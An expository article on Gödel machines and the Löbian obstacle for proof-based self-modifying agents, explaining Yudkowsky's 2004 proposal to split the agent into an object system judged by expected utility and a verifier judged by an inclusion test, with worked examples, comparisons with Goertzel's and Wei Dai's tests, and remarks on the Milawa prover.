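# Splitting a self-improving agent into an object system and a meta-system with different rules for change

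## What is a self-improving agent that acts on proof, and why can it not vouch for its own proofs?

A self-improving agent is a program that acts in an environment and can rewrite its own code, including the code that decides which rewrites to make. A proof-based agent makes a rewrite only after it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite is an improvement. Requiring proof is useful because a bad rewrite can damage the code that would have detected the damage, so an agent that learns by trial and error may get only one trial. However, in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem which implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong mathematical theory cannot prove, in general, that the statements it proves are true. An agent that reasons in such a theory therefore cannot prove that its own proofs, or those of an equally strong successor, are reliable.

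In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, a message to a mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested getting round this by dividing the agent into an object system, which chooses actions in the world, and a meta-system, which checks proofs. The two would change under different rules. He had in mind the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

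### Expected utility and formal proof

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so it ranks above an action certain to yield 4.

A formal theory has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. Examples are Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axiomatisation of the whole numbers, and the set theory ZFC, which is much stronger and in which one can carry out most of mathematics. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule. Finding a proof can be very hard (a search through all candidates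 in order of length takes time exponential in the length of the proof), but checking one is mechanical. A program called a proof verifier tests each line in turn.

Because checking a proof is mechanical, a theory of arithmetic can describe it. If every sentence and every list of sentences has a code number, then "the number n codes a proof of the sentence A" is a statement about whole numbers, which the theory can settle for any particular n. "Some number codes a proof of A" is also a sentence of arithmetic, written $\Box A$ and read "A is provable". *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives the full construction. $\Box A$ is a different sentence from $A$, because it is about whether a certain number exists, even when $A$ is about primes or what a robot will do.

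A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. An exercise in the same chapter gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then so is the enlarged theory, by a theorem of Gödel's discussed below. But the new axiom is then false, and the enlarged theory even proves its own inconsistency.

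### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's machine has a single life of discrete time steps, up to some final step $T$. It receives inputs, produces outputs and collects rewards, and its utility at any moment is the reward it can expect from then on:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state, including its program, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the expectation under a probability distribution $\mu$ that governs how the environment reacts. The designer may know only that $\mu$ belongs to some set of candidates. Other utility functions, such as worst-case performance, would also work as long as someone can define them formally.

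Two programs run side by side from the start. The initial problem solver deals with the environment. It can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Schmidhuber expects it to be mediocre. The proof searcher looks for provably good ways to rewrite the whole system.

The searcher works from axioms that the designer put in the initial code. Hardware axioms state how each part of the machine's state changes from one step to the next; one of Schmidhuber's examples covers a 64-bit instruction pointer that goes up by one per cycle unless a certain bit signals a jump. Reward axioms define what counts as success and the resources each operation uses. One might state, for example, that the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. Environment axioms can be as weak as "the environment follows some computable distribution" or as strong as a complete forecast.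 Other axioms state the utility function, ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. The last group describes the machine's own starting code. The code can contain this description of itself without circularity because a program can include a routine that prints the program.

The searcher runs small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, rather than going through proofs one at a time in order of length. It divides time among the techniques according to a prior probability $P(w)$ for each technique $w$. In phase $i$, it runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique can alter the proof under construction only through a few instructions. For example, one appends an axiom, another applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems, and another reads part of the machine's current state and records it as a theorem. Because these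 instructions cannot add an invalid line, they serve as the verifier, and the machine doesn't need a separate one.

A further instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. By that point the technique has written a candidate rewrite program, *switchprog*, and the target theorem states that running it beats carrying on:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1), Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0), Env(t_1)\big]$$

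The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, except that this one bit has the value shown". If the bit is 1 at time $t_1$, control passes to *switchprog*; if it is 0, the present program continues. The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time themselves. The right-hand side is worth more than the present problem solver alone would earn, because to continue is also to keep searching, and the search may turn up a better rewrite later. (From this Schmidhuber derives a claim that every rewrite is globally optimal.)

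When the machine has proved a target theorem and enough time remains before $t_1$, it sets the bit and *switchprog* takes over. *Switchprog* may overwrite any of the software, including the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function. The only things it cannot change are a few that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

Many useful rewrites would be small. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine controls an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00pm, and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but there may well be a short proof that setting off now is better than staying put, and it can work out the details later. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher value, without calculating either value.

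Earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, which Schmidhuber treats as the nearest relatives of his own, also search for proofs about programs, but their theorem provers never change. The Gödel machine can change its prover, under the same criterion as any other part. It changes its problem solver, its proof searcher or its utility function if and only if it proves the same inequality about the change. That inequality always uses the present utility function, so the machine cannot use a new utility function to justify adopting it. When people asked about a meta-level above the learning, and a level above that, Schmidhuber replied that all such levels are "collapsed into one", because a proof that a rewrite raises utility already takes into account every later rewrite that it makes possible.

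Schmidhuber concedes that the machine will ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, but adds that humans would be no better placed. Another worry is whether anyone can supply the axioms. Schmidhuber thinks the standard axioms of probability are enough, and points to the many proofs about uncertain environments in the machine-learning literature. Yudkowsky was less confident in a message of 22 October 2004. He knew of the axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded expected utility theory, but he had never come across a formal system for expected utility comparable to those for set theory or geometry. He thought that proving a shortcut works some of the time, and so is *probably* worth having, was a different kind of problem from proving that it always gives the right answer. Even with perfect axioms, the machine runs into trouble when the part to be replaced is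 the part that checks proofs.

### Löb's theorem

The reflection principle for a theory T is the collection of conditionals $\Box A \to A$, one for each sentence $A$, where $\Box A$ means that $A$ is provable in T. If T is sound, all of these conditionals are true. But by Löb's theorem, if T contains enough arithmetic, it proves $\Box A \to A$ only when it already proves $A$, so the conditionals it can prove are useless to it.

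(Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had raised in 1952: is a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability itself provable? It is. The equivalence includes $\Box H \to H$, and the theorem does the rest.)

The derivation needs three facts about provability in T:

- If T proves $A$, then T proves $\Box A$. The proof of $A$ has a code number, and T can check it.
- T proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$. Join the two proofs together and add one line.
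- T proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$. This is the first fact carried out inside T, and writing it out takes about a dozen tedious pages.

It also needs the diagonal lemma, Gödel's device for self-reference. For any property of code numbers that T's language can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code has that property. Applied to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then A", the lemma gives a sentence $S$ such that T proves $S \leftrightarrow (\Box S \to A)$. If T proves $\Box A \to A$, then T proves each of the following.

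1. $\Box\big(S \to (\Box S \to A)\big)$. T proves one half of the equivalence, so by the first fact it proves that this half is provable.
2. $\Box S \to (\Box\Box S \to \Box A)$. Distribute the box over the arrows, using the second fact twice.
3. $\Box S \to \Box A$. The third fact gives $\Box S \to \Box\Box S$, which removes the middle condition.
4. $\Box S \to A$. This is where the supposition $\Box A \to A$ comes in.
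5. $S$. Line 4 is exactly what $S$ is equivalent to.
6. $\Box S$. T has just proved $S$, so the first fact applies.
7. $A$. Combine lines 4 and 6.

The argument has the same form as an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which one can apparently prove that he does. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because the steps up to line 3 are harmless and the step to $A$ needs the extra supposition. A theory that made this supposition for every sentence would prove every sentence.

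Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which $A$ is a contradiction, written $\bot$. "T is consistent" is the sentence $\neg\Box\bot$, which is logically the same as $\Box\bot \to \bot$. So if T proves its own consistency, it proves an instance of the reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem it proves $\bot$. A consistent theory of this strength therefore never proves its own consistency. (Historically the order was the reverse. Gödel announced his theorem in 1931.)

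None of this casts doubt on PA or ZFC. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that it is consistent. A mathematician who wants reassurance about PA would therefore have to look elsewhere even if PA could prove its own consistency. For a Gödel machine, lacking the reflection principle is a practical problem because the machine needs it as a premise.

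### What the machine has to prove about a new verifier

Suppose a rewrite would replace the machine's proof-checking instructions with faster ones. The new verifier would then determine which further rewrites happen. Whether the switch raises expected utility depends on whether those rewrites are good, and they are good if the target theorems it accepts are true. As Yudkowsky put it, it seems that before changing to a new prover or verifier, the machine must prove that if the verifier accepts P, then P.

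The self-trust problem arises when the new verifier checks proofs in the same theory T that the machine reasons in. "The verifier accepts a proof of P" then amounts to $\Box P$, and the machine has to prove $\Box P \to P$ in T. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T already proves P. Here the statements P are target theorems about rewrites the machine has not yet found, some of which it might find only after years of further search. It cannot prove them all beforehand, and if it could, it would not need the verifier.

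The problem affects one of Schmidhuber's own examples. He remarks that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the negligible time the change takes. That is intuitively right, but the proof has to show that finding proofs sooner will lead the machine to collect more reward, and this step relies on the premise that acting on the proofs is beneficial.

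Two people on the mailing list thought Yudkowsky was demanding too much. Ben Goertzel suggested that the machine need only prove that whatever the new verifier accepts is either true or something the old verifier would have accepted. Wei Dai observed that a new prover is meant to be faster, so the machine need only prove that the new prover and the current one prove the same theorems. He did not expect that to be difficult, and in many cases it wouldn't be, because the claim is about two programs and Löb's theorem doesn't rule out proving it.

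Yudkowsky replied that this is no longer a proof about utility. If a machine's problem solver repeatedly presses a button that delivers a painful electric shock, a rewrite that makes it do the same thing twice as fast provably preserves its behaviour but makes matters worse. To conclude that faster is better, the machine has to know that the system was already doing something worthwhile. For the problem solver, that is a question about buttons and shocks, which the machine may be able to settle from its axioms, but for the verifier, the machine has to know that accepted proofs lead to good rewrites, which again requires the reflection principle.

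Wei Dai then proposed keeping Schmidhuber's formalism but choosing the axioms more carefully, so that the only way to prove a new verifier useful would be to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs, only faster. Yudkowsky replied that this was not a trivial change and that he would like to see the axioms. The proposal does avoid an immediate contradiction from Löb's theorem, because an axiom stating that "an equivalent, faster verifier is an improvement" doesn't assert $\Box P \to P$ for each P. But the designer now asserts something the machine was supposed to prove, and the assertion is false if the machine is doing harm.

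Adding the reflection principle to the axioms does not solve the problem. If the new axioms cover the enlarged theory itself, that theory proves $\Box A \to A$ for every $A$. By Löb's theorem it then proves every $A$, so the machine can justify any rewrite. If the new axioms cover only the old theory, the enlarged theory still has no guarantee of its own soundness. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same dilemma in a later model of self-modifying agents. An axiom that let the agent trust future versions with the same proof system could justify terrible decisions, but without such an axiom, their safety proof failed in a standard theory like ZFC. They call this the Löbian obstacle, and several later repairs start from it.

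Schmidhuber's paper doesn't discuss Löb's theorem. Its optimality theorem assumes that the machine's formal theory is consistent, which a human author can fairly assume but the machine can't prove within that theory. Strictly speaking, the assumption is also too weak, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as the one above does, and so could yield a false target theorem. Each time the machine acts on a proof, it relies on the theory being sound, at least for target theorems.

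### From Theory-1 down to Theory-0

No consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency, but a stronger theory can prove the consistency of a weaker one. The simplest way to get a stronger theory is to add the weaker theory's consistency as an axiom. For example, let Theory-0 be PA, and let Theory-1 be Theory-0 plus the axiom "Theory-0 is consistent". If Theory-0 is sound, so is Theory-1, because the new axiom is true. Theory-2 likewise adds the axiom "Theory-1 is consistent" to Theory-1, and so on.

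Building the machine with Theory-1 is an obvious repair, but it allows only one rewrite, as Yudkowsky explains in a passage that Paul Fidika (2004) quotes in a reply on the same thread. A Theory-1 prover that requires a proof of its replacement's consistency will write a Theory-0 prover, since that is the kind whose consistency it can prove. The Theory-0 prover can approve no further rewrites. It cannot prove that Theory-0 is consistent, so it cannot approve another Theory-0 prover. It also cannot approve a return to Theory-1, since proving Theory-1 consistent would also prove the consistency of Theory-0, which Theory-1 contains.

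Theory-1 could instead contain the whole reflection principle for Theory-0, which asserts soundness rather than just consistency. This would give the first machine the premise it needs ("if the Theory-0 verifier accepts P, then P"), but the descent would be the same.

A machine that starts with a higher-numbered theory can go through more replacements before it runs out of levels. A machine built on Theory-5 can approve a Theory-4 successor, which can approve a Theory-3 successor, and after five replacements the line ends at Theory-0. A designer could start with Theory-1,000,000 and perhaps not reach the end in their lifetime, but every replacement of the verifier uses up a level, however trivial the improvement. Each successor can also prove strictly less than its parent, which is odd for a machine meant to improve itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a later post on the problem,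 describes the same pattern in AI systems that build their successors in the most obvious way, with the strength of the proof system "stepped down each time".

Infinite towers don't help either. Let Theory-ω be the union of Theory-0, Theory-1, Theory-2 and all the rest. It proves the consistency of each theory in the list, but not its own, so a machine that uses Theory-ω must give its first successor some particular Theory-n, which leaves only n further replacements. Logicians can extend the tower to Theory-(ω+1) and beyond, labeling the levels with infinite numbers called ordinals. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a machine that starts at an infinite level can have only finitely many successors in its line, even though their number isn't fixed at the start.

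## What are the two parts, and what must each prove before it is changed?

The machine descends from Theory-1 to Theory-0 because it requires a proof that its new verifier is consistent, and it can prove this only of a weaker verifier. In October 2004, in a thread on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists, Yudkowsky suggested that the machine instead prove that the new verifier accepts nothing the old one would refuse, without considering whether either is right. This proof doesn't address utility, so the rest of the machine needs a separate rule. His shortest statement of the idea survives in Paul Fidika's reply, which quotes him proposing "two different criteria for modifying two different components" of the Gödel machine.

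The two parts are an object system, which must be provably useful for solving problems, and a meta-system, which checks proofs. Yudkowsky draws the boundary roughly in a longer message of 21 October, where he separates the verifier from "the rest of the Godel Machine". On this reading, the object system includes the proof searcher as well as the part that steers the agent. That seems reasonable, because a bad searcher can waste the machine's time but cannot make the verifier accept an invalid proof. The meta-system is then the verifier and the formal theory whose proofs it checks.

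### The two tests in symbols

Yudkowsky gave both tests in words, and the formulas here are one way of writing them down. Let $T$ be the theory in which the machine reasons, and read $\vdash$ as "proves". $V$ is the present verifier, which checks proofs in $T$. $O$ is the present object system, $O'$ is a candidate to replace it, and $EU$ is expected utility by the machine's present utility function. The machine may replace $O$ with $O'$ if it finds a proof showing that

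$$T \vdash \mathrm{Correct}(V) \to EU(O') > EU(O)$$

$\mathrm{Correct}(V)$ is the assumption that the verifier accepts only correct theorems about the object level. Yudkowsky included it but doubted that one could "get away with this". Many rewrites don't need it, but one that speeds up the proof searcher, as in Schmidhuber's example, does need it.

For the meta-system, let $V'$ be a candidate verifier, and let $\Box_V A$ mean that $V$ accepts some proof of the sentence $A$. The inclusion test is

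$$T \vdash \forall A\,\big(\Box_{V'} A \to \Box_V A\big)$$

The quantifier $\forall A$ ranges over the code numbers of all sentences. In words, $T$ proves that the old verifier admits every theorem the new one admits.

This formula does not include expected utility, and $A$ always has a box in front of it, unlike in the reflection principle $\Box A \to A$, where the second $A$ has none. If $A$ is a sentence about street traffic, the reflection principle yields a conclusion about street traffic, whereas the inclusion test yields only a conclusion about what a certain program accepts. A copy of the present verifier therefore passes at once, because if $V'$ is the same as $V$, the formula becomes $\Box_V A \to \Box_V A$, which is a truth of logic. When the machine had to prove consistency, even a copy used up a level.

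### An illustration: the delivery agent

In an invented example, a delivery agent reasons in a sound theory $T$ that contains arithmetic and some axioms about the streets of its town. Its utility falls by 1 for every minute its van spends on the daily round. Its current route planner produces a 40-minute round, and the proof searcher finds another planner whose round takes 35 minutes.

The planner belongs to the object system, so the agent has to prove that the swap raises expected utility. From the street axioms, it can derive that the daily score would rise from −40 to −35. If installing the new planner delays the van by a minute, the first day's score would still be −36. The agent completes the proof without assuming anything about the verifier, then makes the swap.

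Next the agent considers replacing its verifier, which takes 10 seconds to check a typical proof. This verifier searches the whole list whenever a line relies on earlier lines. A candidate uses an index instead and takes 1 second. The agent can prove by induction on the number of lines that the two programs give the same verdict on every list of sentences. This proves inclusion, so the agent installs the faster verifier.

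The proof doesn't involve vans, minutes or the gain in speed, so a candidate that took 100 seconds would also have passed. Yudkowsky noticed this gap, and it was unclear to him how the machine would judge one admissible meta-system better than another.

The last candidate works like the 1-second verifier but also accepts the sentence "$T$ is consistent", written $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, as an axiom, so it accepts a one-line proof of $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. To adopt this verifier, the agent would have to prove in $T$ that the old verifier also accepts some proof of $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. But if $T$ is consistent, the old verifier accepts no such proof, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (discussed in the chapter on consistency in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*). Since $T$ is sound, it cannot prove the false claim that the old verifier accepts one, so the agent keeps its current verifier.

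$T$ cannot prove that the candidate fails, either. That would require proving that some sentence has no proof in $T$, which would amount to proving $T$ consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. The agent rejects the candidate only because it lacks a proof, even though nothing is wrong with the candidate. Since $T$ is sound, the new axiom is true, and so is everything that follows from it in $T$. The agent loses the use of these extra truths, so it will never install a planner whose merits it could prove only with the help of $\mathrm{Con}(T)$.

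A designer might accept this loss because a verifier that admits more theorems isn't necessarily better. Ben Goertzel had remarked on the list that an inconsistent system escapes the limits of theorem-proving, though at obvious risk. Yudkowsky replied on 22 October that such a system can prove everything, but that he would not call this power unless it tended to prove useful and true things over others. $T$ cannot in general distinguish a sound extension of itself from an unsound one, and the agent adopts neither under the inclusion test.

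### Proofs or theorems?

The message of 21 October words the inclusion test twice, as though the two versions meant the same. The new verifier must accept only theorems that are admissible under the old one; "i.e.", Yudkowsky continues, any proof acceptable to the new verifier must be acceptable to the old. The version about proofs is in fact stricter. If $V(p, A)$ means that $V$ accepts the list $p$ as a proof of $A$, it is

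$$T \vdash \forall p\, \forall A\,\big(V'(p, A) \to V(p, A)\big)$$

The version about theorems, in the same notation, is

$$T \vdash \forall A\,\big(\exists p\, V'(p, A) \to \exists q\, V(q, A)\big)$$

Here the old verifier may need a different proof, $q$. Inclusion of proofs implies inclusion of theorems, since $q$ can be $p$ itself. The converse fails if the new verifier has an extra rule of inference. Suppose that the old verifier has one rule, which leads from $B$ and $B \to C$ to $C$. The new verifier also lets a proof go directly from $A \to B$ and $B \to C$ to $A \to C$. The old verifier rejects that step but, in a common system of axioms for logic, accepts a detour of five lines:

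1. $(B \to C) \to (A \to (B \to C))$, an axiom.
2. $A \to (B \to C)$, by the rule.
3. $(A \to (B \to C)) \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C))$, another axiom.
4. $(A \to B) \to (A \to C)$, by the rule.
5. $A \to C$, by the rule.

Anyone can expand a proof that uses the shortcut into one that doesn't. $T$ can prove that this expansion always works, so the new verifier passes the test for theorems but fails the test for proofs.

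If the designer chooses the version about proofs, the agent can adopt a program that does the same checking faster, or one that rejects more proofs. The version about theorems also allows new rules, abbreviations and proof formats, provided that $T$ can show how to translate them back. These could be much more useful than faster checking, because in a blind search for proofs, saving four lines at every such step may help more than saving nine seconds on each verification.

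But the more generous version relies more heavily on $T$. Suppose $T$ proves inclusion of proofs and the claim is false. Then there is a particular list that $V'$ accepts and $V$ rejects. $T$ can prove both verdicts by carrying out the computations, so it proves a contradiction. So if $T$ is consistent, any inclusion of proofs it proves is true.

The version about theorems needs more than a consistent theory. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that its own verifier admits every sentence. An agent reasoning in this theory could prove inclusion of theorems for any candidate, even a program that accepts every string as a proof of everything. Nobody would choose this theory on purpose, but it shows that the version about theorems can fail badly where the version about proofs would still work.

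Yudkowsky seems to have mainly meant theorems. The same message ends with a requirement on the "admissible sentences" of the new verifier, and the passage in Fidika's reply mentions only theorems. Below, unqualified "inclusion" means inclusion of theorems.

### Three tests from the thread

Goertzel and Wei Dai had each offered a test of their own for a new verifier. The three are easiest to compare as conditions on a sentence $A$:

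- Wei Dai: $\Box_{V'} A \leftrightarrow \Box_V A$. The two verifiers admit the same theorems.
- Yudkowsky: $\Box_{V'} A \to \Box_V A$. The new verifier admits only theorems of the old.
- Goertzel: $\Box_{V'} A \to (A \lor \Box_V A)$. Whatever the new verifier admits is either true or a theorem of the old.

Wei Dai's condition implies Yudkowsky's, because an equivalence contains both directions. Yudkowsky's implies Goertzel's, because adding an alternative to a conclusion only weakens it. Neither implication can be reversed.

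A verifier that drops one of the old axioms passes Yudkowsky's test but fails Wei Dai's, unless the axiom was redundant. Dropping an axiom may be sensible if it is rarely useful and checking proofs without it is faster. But a verifier that accepts nothing also passes Yudkowsky's test. An agent that installed it could never approve another rewrite of either part, since changes to the object system also need proofs that the verifier accepts. Wei Dai's test rules out such a verifier. His later version, which Yudkowsky quotes, requires the new verifier to accept the same *proofs*, and would exclude the shortcut rule as well.

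In Goertzel's test, as in the reflection principle, $A$ appears without a box. The agent therefore cannot state the test as one sentence of $T$, because that would require a formula meaning "the sentence with this code number is true". Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory of this kind can define such a formula for its own language. $T$ would have to prove Goertzel's condition separately for each sentence. Yudkowsky had brought up Tarski's result in an earlier post, which Michael Roy Ames quoted on 19 October.

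Goertzel's test allows some verifiers that Yudkowsky's excludes. For example, a new verifier might accept everything the old one accepts, plus the sentence $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, but not let proofs use that sentence as a premise. $T$ can prove that $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ is either true or a theorem of $T$. If $T$ is consistent, $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ is true, and if $T$ is inconsistent, it proves everything, including $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. The new verifier therefore passes Goertzel's test, though an agent can do very little with $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ under this restriction.

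A new verifier that can use $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ as a premise, as in the delivery example, also fails Goertzel's test. Let $A$ be a contradiction. Since $A$ is never true, only the other alternative remains, and $T$ must prove that if the enlarged theory is inconsistent, then $T$ is too. The enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly when $T$ proves its own inconsistency, so $T$ must prove "if $T$ proves that $T$ is inconsistent, then $T$ is inconsistent". This is an instance of the reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem $T$ proves it only if $T$ already proves its own inconsistency, which no sound theory does.

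For a sound $T$, the verdicts on these candidates are as follows.

| New verifier | Wei Dai (same theorems) | Inclusion of theorems | Inclusion of proofs | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same checks, with an index | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adds the shortcut rule | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Drops an axiom that is not redundant | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Accepts nothing | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
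| Adds $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, with no use as a premise | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Adds $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ as a usable axiom | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

### A line of replacements

Inclusion is transitive. If the third verifier admits only theorems of the second, and the second only theorems of the first, then the third admits only theorems of the first. As long as the inclusions the agent has proved are true, its latest verifier will never admit a theorem that the original would not, however many replacements the agent makes. A designer who trusts the original theory can then trust every later one too.

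This works only if each new meta-system also applies the test. Suppose that a candidate accepts exactly the old theorems but has a different rule for replacing verifiers, such as "install any verifier you like". It would pass the formula above, which compares only theorems, and could then install anything as the next verifier. The machine has to compare the rules for replacement as well as the theorems. Yudkowsky thought that the old formal system would need to contain a full copy of itself, by some form of diagonalisation, the device behind Gödel's self-referring sentences. The machine would then prove that the new system, together with its copy of itself, embeds in the old system together with the old system's copy of itself.

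He had not seen mathematics that did this, in Schmidhuber's paper or elsewhere. He had not formalised the argument either, and warned that it might contain "some catastrophic flaw". He also saw that parts of the architecture, such as the interface between the verifier and everything else, would have to stay fixed. This undercuts Schmidhuber's claim that the machine can modify all of its software.

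The set of admissible theorems can stay the same or shrink along such a line, but it can't grow. Fidika thought the real problem was that an agent can't add to itself, and he argued that no division into levels would solve it. In his example, a machine is asked to print the first string of $n$ bits that no program shorter than $n$ bits can print, where $n$ is larger than the combined length of the machine's code, the question and the number $n$ itself. Whatever string the machine prints, its code and the question together form a program of fewer than $n$ bits that prints the same string, so the answer is wrong. He added that the machine can't reliably recognise a better design that would answer correctly either, because a search through all designs with the machine as judge would itself be a short program.

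The argument is sound, but it applies to any program that works without outside help, whether or not it is divided (Fidika includes humans). Yudkowsky's two tests require the agent to prove something about one proposed rewrite at a time. Many useful rewrites, like the delivery agent's new planner, don't require it to solve problems of this kind.

Yudkowsky was dissatisfied for a different reason. He called the inclusion rule an interesting solution but was more interested in an AI that could weigh the merits of intuitionistic against classical mathematics. Intuitionistic mathematics does without the general principle "$A$ or not $A$", so if the other axioms stay the same, all its theorems are also classical theorems. The inclusion rule therefore lets an agent with a classical verifier switch to an intuitionistic one without considering which kind of mathematics is better. The agent cannot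 switch back, even if it later finds good reasons to prefer the classical kind.

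## What has to be assumed for the design to work?

The inclusion test only compares a new verifier with the old one, so passing it is no evidence that either does any good. The design therefore depends on assumptions about the machine its designers first build. Yudkowsky himself raised most of these assumptions in the message of 21 October 2004.

### The object system is already doing something good

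In Yudkowsky's shock-button example, suppose that the object system presses once a minute and that each press costs 10 units of utility. At double speed, utility falls by 20 a minute instead of 10, and an hour costs 1,200 instead of 600. If each press had been worth +10, the same proof would have gone with a gain from 10 to 20. In general, if a minute of the old program is worth $u$, a minute of the faster one is worth $2u$, and

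$$2u > u \quad \text{only if} \quad u > 0$$

The proof that the two programs behave alike leaves $u$ open, so the machine has to get its sign from somewhere else.

When the rewrite belongs to the object system, the expected-utility test requires the machine to look for it. If the reward axioms include the penalty of 10 for each button press, the machine can prove that the faster program is worse than the slower one, and that a program that never presses the button is better than both. The machine doesn't have to assume that the object system works.

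The assumption matters when the axioms don't determine the sign of $u$. It also matters when the rewrite changes the meta-system, because the inclusion test ignores utility. For example, a faster verifier might leave more processor time for the problem solver. If the problem solver is pressing the button, the shocks come faster, but the new verifier still passes the test. A designer could build in the premise that the object system works, but Yudkowsky observed that this is good knowledge only if the object system does work.

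Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, under which the machine may make any change that provably doesn't make things worse. In the comments on *AI reflection problem*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, one participant thought that this removed the need to show that an equivalent verifier is an improvement. That is true if the rewrite provably has no effect on utility, since $u \geq u$. But a speed-up does affect utility, and if it lowers utility from $-10$ to $-20$, it fails even the relaxed condition.

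### The verifier is right about the object level

Some rewrites of the object system help only through later proofs. Suppose the delivery agent could speed up its proof searcher and so install two new route planners a year instead of one. This is an improvement if the planners are as good as the accepted theorems imply. That premise follows from the assumption $\mathrm{Correct}(V)$, which Yudkowsky wasn't sure one could make.

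If the assumption is false, the agent's proof is still valid but no longer supports the rewrite, because $T$ proves only that the faster searcher is better if $V$ is correct. The agent installs the faster searcher anyway. If the verifier sometimes accepts a false theorem, such as that a 60-minute round takes 35 minutes, the agent may now install bad planners at twice the rate.

Another participant in the discussion of *AI reflection problem* raised a further difficulty, framed in terms of consistency rather than correctness. A machine that chooses actions that are good on the assumption that it is consistent could copy its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that let it make the copy. This is because it in effect acts on proofs in a stronger theory, $T$ plus that assumption, but can vouch only for proofs in $T$.

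Designers can try to justify the assumption from outside the machine. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis did this in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker while it runs. Myreen and Davis split the claim that a prover is trustworthy into three parts: the logic is sound, the source code follows the logic, and the system that runs the code executes it correctly. They proved all three, down to the machine code, in HOL4, a theorem prover with a stronger logic. They found two minor bugs but no error that could make Milawa prove a falsehood. One bug let through definitions with malformed parameter lists and could probably have caused undefined behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system.

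Trust then rests on HOL4. Davis's earlier thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, starts from a checker simple enough for mathematicians to judge by ordinary scrutiny. Either approach would help with the mathematical part of a Gödel machine's verifier. But the delivery agent's verifier also accepts theorems that depend on axioms about streets and rewards, and no proof about the code can show that those axioms are true.

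### Some parts never change

The interface between the verifier and the rest of the machine sends the verifier a candidate proof, receives a verdict, and lets the rewrite run only if the verdict is favourable. If a rewrite changed the last step so that every rewrite ran, the verdicts would have no effect. The verifier would be as sound as before, and the change would pass the inclusion test, because the set of admissible theorems would be the same. Yudkowsky's requirement of a fixed interface rules out such a change.

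A working design would probably also need a fixed rule for deciding whether a proposed rewrite belongs to the object system or the meta-system, and so which test it must pass. It would need another to stop a rewrite of the route planner from changing part of the verifier as well. In Schmidhuber's machine, *switchprog* can write almost anywhere in memory. A divided machine would have to restrict which parts of memory each kind of rewrite can change.

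Milawa gives a small example of such protection. Its kernel, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, contains the initial proof checker and the loop that handles the user's commands. One command replaces the checker, but the same loop continues to handle commands. The kernel also uses a print function to announce theorems. Myreen and Davis note that this function isn't available inside Milawa's logic. If it were, a user could define a function that prints a false statement as though Milawa had proved it, even if the checker were correct.

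Fixed parts limit how much faster the machine can become. If the interface takes up 5% of the running time and the machine can never improve it, then making everything else infinitely fast makes the whole machine only 20 times faster. Schmidhuber says the slowdowns that Hutter's hard-wired provers can never remove are typically far greater than a factor of $10^{1000}$, though a fixed interface need not slow the machine nearly as much as a fixed prover. Fixed parts also affect the optimality theorem, which Schmidhuber says "crucially depends on the fact that there is no unmodifiable software at all". However, the theorem covers only changes that the machine makes by proving a target theorem, and a divided machine changes its verifier without proving one.

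### The formal system contains a copy of itself

Yudkowsky wanted the formal system to contain a copy of itself so that each successor would have to carry the same test. He had no formal version, but a simple one is possible.

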